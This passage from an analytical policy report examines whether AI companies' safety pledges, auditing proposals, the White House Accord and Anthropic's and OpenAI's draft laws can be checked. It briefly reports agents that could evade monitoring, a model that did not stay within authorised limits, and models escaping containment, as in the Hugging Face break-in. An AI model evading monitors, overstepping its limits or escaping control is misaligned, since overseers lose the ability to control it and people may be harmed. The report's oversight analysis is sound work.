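Outsiders also had little chance to check the decision. OpenAI published its account on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production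 safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. This is good evidence that internal tests can stop the release of a valuable product, but it doesn't establish that they will next time, because OpenAI had not publicly committed to a pass mark.

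The table applies the test from the start of this section to all four cases.

| Promise | Trigger or deadline | Could outsiders check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would assist a safer project close to AGI | A suggested probability, with nobody named to estimate it | No | Too vague to test; never clearly withdrawn |
| OpenAI would give 20% of its computing power to alignment | Four years from July 2023 | Only with OpenAI's internal records | Probably broken in substance |
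| Anthropic would pause without adequate safeguards | Safety levels in its own policy | Partly | Openly revised |
| OpenAI would resume training once confident in its safeguards | OpenAI's own confidence | They could check some repairs, but not the confidence | Apparently kept, though hard to break |

### What could an auditor find out?

Most of the uncertainty in these cases exists because outsiders lack information that the companies have. Companies can't publish all of it, since a full description of a security system would help attackers. Other industries handle this by letting independent auditors see confidential records and publish their conclusions.

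*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how far people can rely on an audit. They range from the lowest level, where the auditor mostly accepts what the company says, to the highest, where the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
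|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between a company's documents and its practice | Available |
| AAL-2 | Months; some access to models' internals, records of computing power and staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
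| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and that higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a frontier developer. Companies may worry more about the staff time audits would take and the secrets auditors would see.

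An AAL-2 audit could probably have settled the argument over OpenAI's 20% pledge, because auditors at that level see records of how a company allocates its computing power. OpenAI would still have had to say which of the two meanings it intended. Auditors could also read the safety cases that OpenAI now prepares before major reinforcement learning runs. Altman described these in September and said he hoped other laboratories would build on the approach, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

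Confirming a pause is harder, because an AAL-2 auditor could verify that the known training runs had stopped but might miss one the company had hidden. Ruling out a large secret run requires AAL-3, where auditors continuously account for the company's computing power. There is no evidence that OpenAI secretly trained models during its September pause. But auditors would face the same problem if rivals agreed to slow down, and each rival would then have more reason to cheat. No level of audit could verify whether OpenAI had kept the promise in its Charter, because nobody has defined the condition it depends on.

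The paper's authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now assess frontier developers and could gain work if auditing spreads. They also recommend restrictions on auditors, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and an outside body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. They also want a finding to expire when the facts behind it change, which is sensible because a company can alter its model the week after an audit.

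### Will the White House Accord be different?

Companies made new commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. The six signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both were among the six highest scorers in the study of the 2023 commitments.

The Accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord itself sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Business Standard describes four layers of oversight, which the table compares with the audit levels. The last two columns are an assessment of what outsiders would need.

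| What signatories agreed to | What anyone could check | What would take an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor models in training and use, and stop them from hacking systems | Whether the company publishes a description | AAL-2 to see whether the controls work; AAL-3 to cover every major training run |
| Have an internal team that tests the controls and gets problems fixed | Whether the team exists | AAL-2, including staff interviews |
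| Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator | The auditor's name and published findings | The level depends on the access the company gives |
| Have an independent board committee that oversees the controls | Who sits on the committee | AAL-2, including records of decisions |

The third promise improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no way to monitor whether companies kept them. But the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. One company could hire a firm to question a single model for three weeks while another let evaluators spend a year among its staff, and both could truthfully say they had an independent evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. The promise would mean much more if the signatories adopted those levels as their common standard.

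Companies could also satisfy parts of the Accord without changing anything. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework already described an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee on safety and security. Whether these meet the Accord's terms depends partly on how independent the committee is, but their existence does not show that signing made OpenAI safer.

The clearest steps on outside evaluation since September have been METR's work inside Anthropic and the agreements OpenAI has made with four outside organisations. Some of these assessments last long enough for AAL-2, but the level they reach also depends on how much the evaluators can see and whether they can examine the whole company. Both companies' chief executives had promised embedded evaluators before the Accord, so the Accord deserves at most part of the credit for these steps.

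Signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. On 4 October, Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force". It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish what they have done about each commitment six months after making it, which for the Accord would be the end of March 2027. A useful company report would name the auditor, describe the auditor's access and list the problems the auditor found that the company has not yet fixed.

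## Do the companies' policy proposals serve their own interests?

OpenAI and Anthropic want Congress to make some of their voluntary commitments compulsory, and both are trying to influence the law's contents. Some critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that rules or regulators come to serve the industry they should restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and get it designed mainly for their own benefit.

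A company can benefit from a law without having captured it. For example, a carmaker with good brakes gains from a strict braking standard, but so do other people on the road. The problem arises when a company's influence makes the law worse for everyone else.

### How a safety law could favour AI companies

A rule that costs every developer the same amount is a minor expense for a large company and might ruin a small one. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules for companies with many lawyers would let those companies shut out newcomers.

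The cost of audits probably wouldn't keep new developers out of the market. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold in Anthropic's June framework would spend 0.2% of its revenue on a $1 million audit. Delay could be a bigger barrier. If a new developer had to wait six months for a government test, it would earn nothing from its model during that time, while an established rival could keep selling its previous model.

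David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, expects such delays. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes him calling Amodei's idea of federal oversight a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving licence offices known for their queues. In October 2025 he had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

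Companies could also get their existing practices written into law. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Such a law requires little change from its supporters, though it stops them from abandoning the practices later. SB 53 also exempts smaller developers, so it does little to keep them out of the market.

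Evaluators may depend on the companies they assess. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, those who find few problems may get more work. Companies might also accept weak federal rules in exchange for pre-emption, where federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. They could then end up with fewer obligations than before Congress acted.

A company's support for a popular, inexpensive rule is weak evidence of its motives, because sincere and self-interested companies may both support it. Better evidence is whether the company supports rules that go against its own interests, and whether its lobbyists ask for the same things as its chief executive.

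### What was in Anthropic's draft bill?

Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill on 16 October 2026. Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the draft among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthropic is the only company known to have backed the draft, although Common Dreams calls it "industry-created". Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translates the June framework into legislative language.

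The draft would have required frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Independent evaluators would have assessed the developers periodically and had 72 hours to report any imminent danger. Developers could have paid the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

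The main rival proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The table compares the two bills with the law Amodei outlined on 30 November. Its main sources are *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank.

| | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's November outline |
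|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | Commerce must persuade a federal judge that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The government can halt deployment | Regulators can block a model through a defined administrative process |
| Outside evaluators | Register with Commerce but certify themselves | Must meet federal requirements | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| New federal safety standards | Almost no power to set them | Strong power to set them | An agency sets them for each capability threshold |
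| State law | Overrides many rules on frontier AI and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides many rules on frontier AI | States can go further in most areas |

Anthropic's draft would have let Commerce block a model only if the department could show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that this excludes fraud carried out with AI. Anthropic took the threshold from California law, but that doesn't make it suitable for deciding when to block a model. California requires developers to plan for catastrophic risks long before they are imminent, whereas Commerce could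 not have acted until they were.

The judge would have decided every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

Calvin also argues that the draft would probably have made it harder for a court to stop a dangerous model, because states would have lost their power to do so. This could have mattered soon, since eight states are suing OpenAI and want a court to forbid further tests of advanced models until adequate safeguards are in place, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

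The draft was stronger in other ways. It would have let a judge stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and required developers to report when a model escaped containment and got into outside systems. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore probably have required a report, although the damage was far below the threshold for blocking a model. Hashim also thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on the risks of automated AI research.

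### Did Anthropic lobby for less than it says it wants?

In October, Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with doing more than other developers. He thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave the government almost no power to write new rules and less power to shut down a model in an emergency. He later added the milder criticism that, without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. He hoped Anthropic would support the stronger bills he expected to follow.

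He was much harsher in a 30 November statement quoted by Common Dreams. He praised Amodei's new essay but wrote that Anthropic had used its influence to support "exactly one federal bill", and that the bill attempted nothing the essay asks for. He rejected the explanation that the weak draft was an accident and predicted that Anthropic would continue to oppose strong federal and state laws.

This criticism is partly overstated, because the draft did include independent evaluation and a way to block models, although both were weaker than in the essay. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei also uses the essay to ask Congress to pass three bills on chips and China. His support for these bills is poor evidence that he is willing to accept regulation of Anthropic, however, because restricting China's access to chips would mostly burden chipmakers and Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

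Bullock is right about the most important differences. The draft had no waiting period before a new model could help build its successor, and it did not tie safety standards to capability. It also failed Anthropic's own test for pre-emption, because in its June framework the company opposed overriding state law unless the federal rules met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. In comments included in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, noted that the draft was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state law.

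Cimino answered the critics in October, before Bullock's later statement. He wrote that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some of Amodei's ideas were too new to put into legislative language. He promised to revise the section on pre-emption so that states would keep an important role, such as setting standards for evaluators. He also said Anthropic was considering how to stop companies from shopping around for lenient evaluators.

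Cimino said that the government's power to block models needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use it. Anthropic has reason to fear abuse. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. Bullock acknowledged in October that a company could take safety seriously and still want to limit powers that a hostile president might misuse.

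That fear could explain why Anthropic wanted a judge to approve any suspension, and might even explain why it did not want the government to license evaluators. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic would also have taken powers away from the states, which could check a hostile or negligent president.

A bill may have needed pre-emption to pass. Cimino wrote that some members of Congress were reluctant to support a law that did not constrain regulation at either level. A June draft of the bipartisan bill would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for audits of the main developers twice a year. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it. Anthropic offered this compromise in its own bill before anyone had forced it to, although companies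 did not invent the idea.

Six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei wrote that federal law should primarily be "a floor rather than a ceiling". This is a real change of position, though it is impossible to know whether Anthropic would have made it without the criticism.

### What does OpenAI want from Congress and the states?

In its *OpenAI public policy agenda*, published on 3 June, OpenAI (2026) called on Congress to require CAISI, the federal AI safety body, to evaluate the most capable models. CAISI would also help create a system of independent assessors and monitor progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI would support pre-emption of state laws on the same risks once such a framework was in place. The agenda did not propose a power to block a model that failed its evaluation, so developers might have had to submit to testing without being bound by the results.

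In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. That month, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic said their most advanced models needed regulation and independent testing before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). This was stricter than asking only for evaluations, but OpenAI's call did not commit the company to supporting any particular bill.

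The table shows the two companies' positions on four state measures. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require developers to be open about catastrophic risks and safety incidents. SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have let approved private organisations certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits.

| State measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Supports it as a common framework for states | Endorsed it in 2025; the October draft would have overridden much of it |
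| New York's RAISE Act | Supports it as a common framework for states | Criticised some definitions as too broad in 2025; the October draft would have overridden much of it |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Supports it as a common framework for states | The October draft would have overridden much of it |
| California's SB 813 | Not among the measures its June agenda supports | No known public position |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported state laws and proposed federal laws that would override them. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a federal law that required everything the state laws did and more would let developers follow one set of rules without the public losing any protection. But OpenAI does not specify how strong the federal framework would have to be, and Anthropic specified this in June but then proposed something weaker.

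Both companies have also asked for policies that would help their businesses. OpenAI's agenda supports predictable tax incentives for data centres and programmes to help small businesses adopt AI, which would bring the company customers. But OpenAI also wants data centres to pay the extra electricity costs they cause, which would make its own expansion more expensive.

Anthropic seems to have consistently supported holding AI companies liable for harm, though this could be fairly costly for it. California's SB 1047, proposed in 2024, would have let the state act against a developer before its AI caused any harm. A letter attributed to Anthropic, discussed in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, asked the state to focus instead on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Amodei now wants rules that apply before harm occurs, but he also wants companies that follow them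 to remain liable if they fail to take reasonable care. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would more likely ask for compliance to shield it from lawsuits, as SB 813 would have done.

### Where does the political money go?

In a post quoted by Curi and colleagues, Bores wrote that "there is a long history of tech companies messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In California, the company spent at least $90,000 in a year on promoting policies favourable to data centres. The spending on Congress shows that Anthropic wants more influence, but we can't tell from the amount alone whether it wants stronger or weaker laws.

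Election spending is more informative because the recipients take sides. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It then campaigned against Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are not evidence of OpenAI's official position. But lawmakers may reasonably wonder how firmly OpenAI supports the act when its president helped fund that campaign.

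Meta put $65 million into politics ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to reporting by Teddy Schleifer quoted by thezvi, and then withdrew $25 million. The remaining $40 million was twice Anthropic's donation. The recipients included political groups Meta had set up, such as the American Technology Excellence Project, which supports candidates favourable to the AI industry.

### Too weak, or a way to keep out rivals?

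Critics who want stricter rules and critics who want fewer both accuse Anthropic of serving its own interests, but they fear different laws. Calvin and Bores fear a law that changes little and blocks better ones, while Sacks and Le Pogam fear one strict enough to slow everyone down and protect the leading companies. The same law is unlikely to do both. The October draft is more open to the first criticism because Commerce could rarely have delayed a model under it. Amodei's November outline is more open to the second because it would let regulators hold back new models for more reasons.

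Le Pogam also objects that Amodei devotes pages to making AI trustworthy and none to making regulators trustworthy. The objection is a good reason to require published standards and allow appeals to a court. But the June shutdown of Fable 5 shows that officials already have strong powers over AI companies, so the lack of a dedicated law doesn't prevent abuse.

Hot Air argues that funding, friendships and family ties connect Anthropic to much of the AI safety movement, so supposedly independent evaluators would really be the company's associates. Its claim that Anthropic and its circle control the whole system is too strong, since Amodei would also let government agencies do the testing. But financial ties could influence even an evaluator who is trying to be fair, which is a good reason to make evaluators disclose them, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors.

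Other critics worry about the harms the companies leave out. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of threats to humanity distracts from existing dangers, such as the military use of AI. Anthropic's draft partly supports her point, because it covered only three kinds of catastrophe. A law can reasonably deal with one kind of danger at a time, but companies benefit if legislators assume that such a law deals with all of them.

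Anthropic published its June framework while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A reputation for safety could help with both. Since the share sale in November, Anthropic has had public shareholders who may object to expensive precautions. Before the sale, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports.

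The critics can have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Le Pogam runs an AI company. Investors and start-ups may gain from lighter rules, just as established developers may gain from badly designed ones.

### What can the companies say in their defence?

Some of the proposals would cost the companies money. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The six-week delay to its next model is a recent example. It came as Google was releasing models quickly, with four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The delay also protects Anthropic's property, because the company is using part of the time to make the model's weights harder to steal.

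Amodei's proposed waiting period would be an odd choice for a company that wanted to protect its lead. The wait sets a company back further if its new models greatly speed up its research, so the rule would slow the most those companies that are best at using AI to build AI. Anthropic is probably one of them, so the rule would give its slower rivals a chance to catch up.

Common rules would also remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 5% of its profits if every company adopts it, but 20% if that company adopts it alone, because customers move to less restricted models. A company willing to give up 10% of its profits for safety would support a law requiring the safeguard but would not adopt it alone. It might look hypocritical for not acting, although it sincerely wants the rule.

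This argument fits the November essay much better than the October draft. A company that wants to be careful without losing customers needs a law that its least careful competitor can't easily evade, and the October draft's self-certified evaluators would have made evasion easier.

A proposal can be good whatever its author's motives. Drug companies profit when governments ban counterfeit medicines, but the ban still protects patients. Legislators should judge a waiting period by whether it gives people enough time to test a model, not by whether Anthropic likes it. Motives matter more when legislators must rely on a company's private evidence, such as evidence of how quickly AI is speeding up the company's research. In those cases, legislators should ask for an independent check before writing the company's figures into law.

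Bullock has suggested a test of Anthropic's sincerity in which someone writes the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei says that advocating for as many of his five principles as possible will be one of his top priorities. The Congress that meets in January 2027 could introduce such a bill, and lobbying records would then help show whether Anthropic worked for it.
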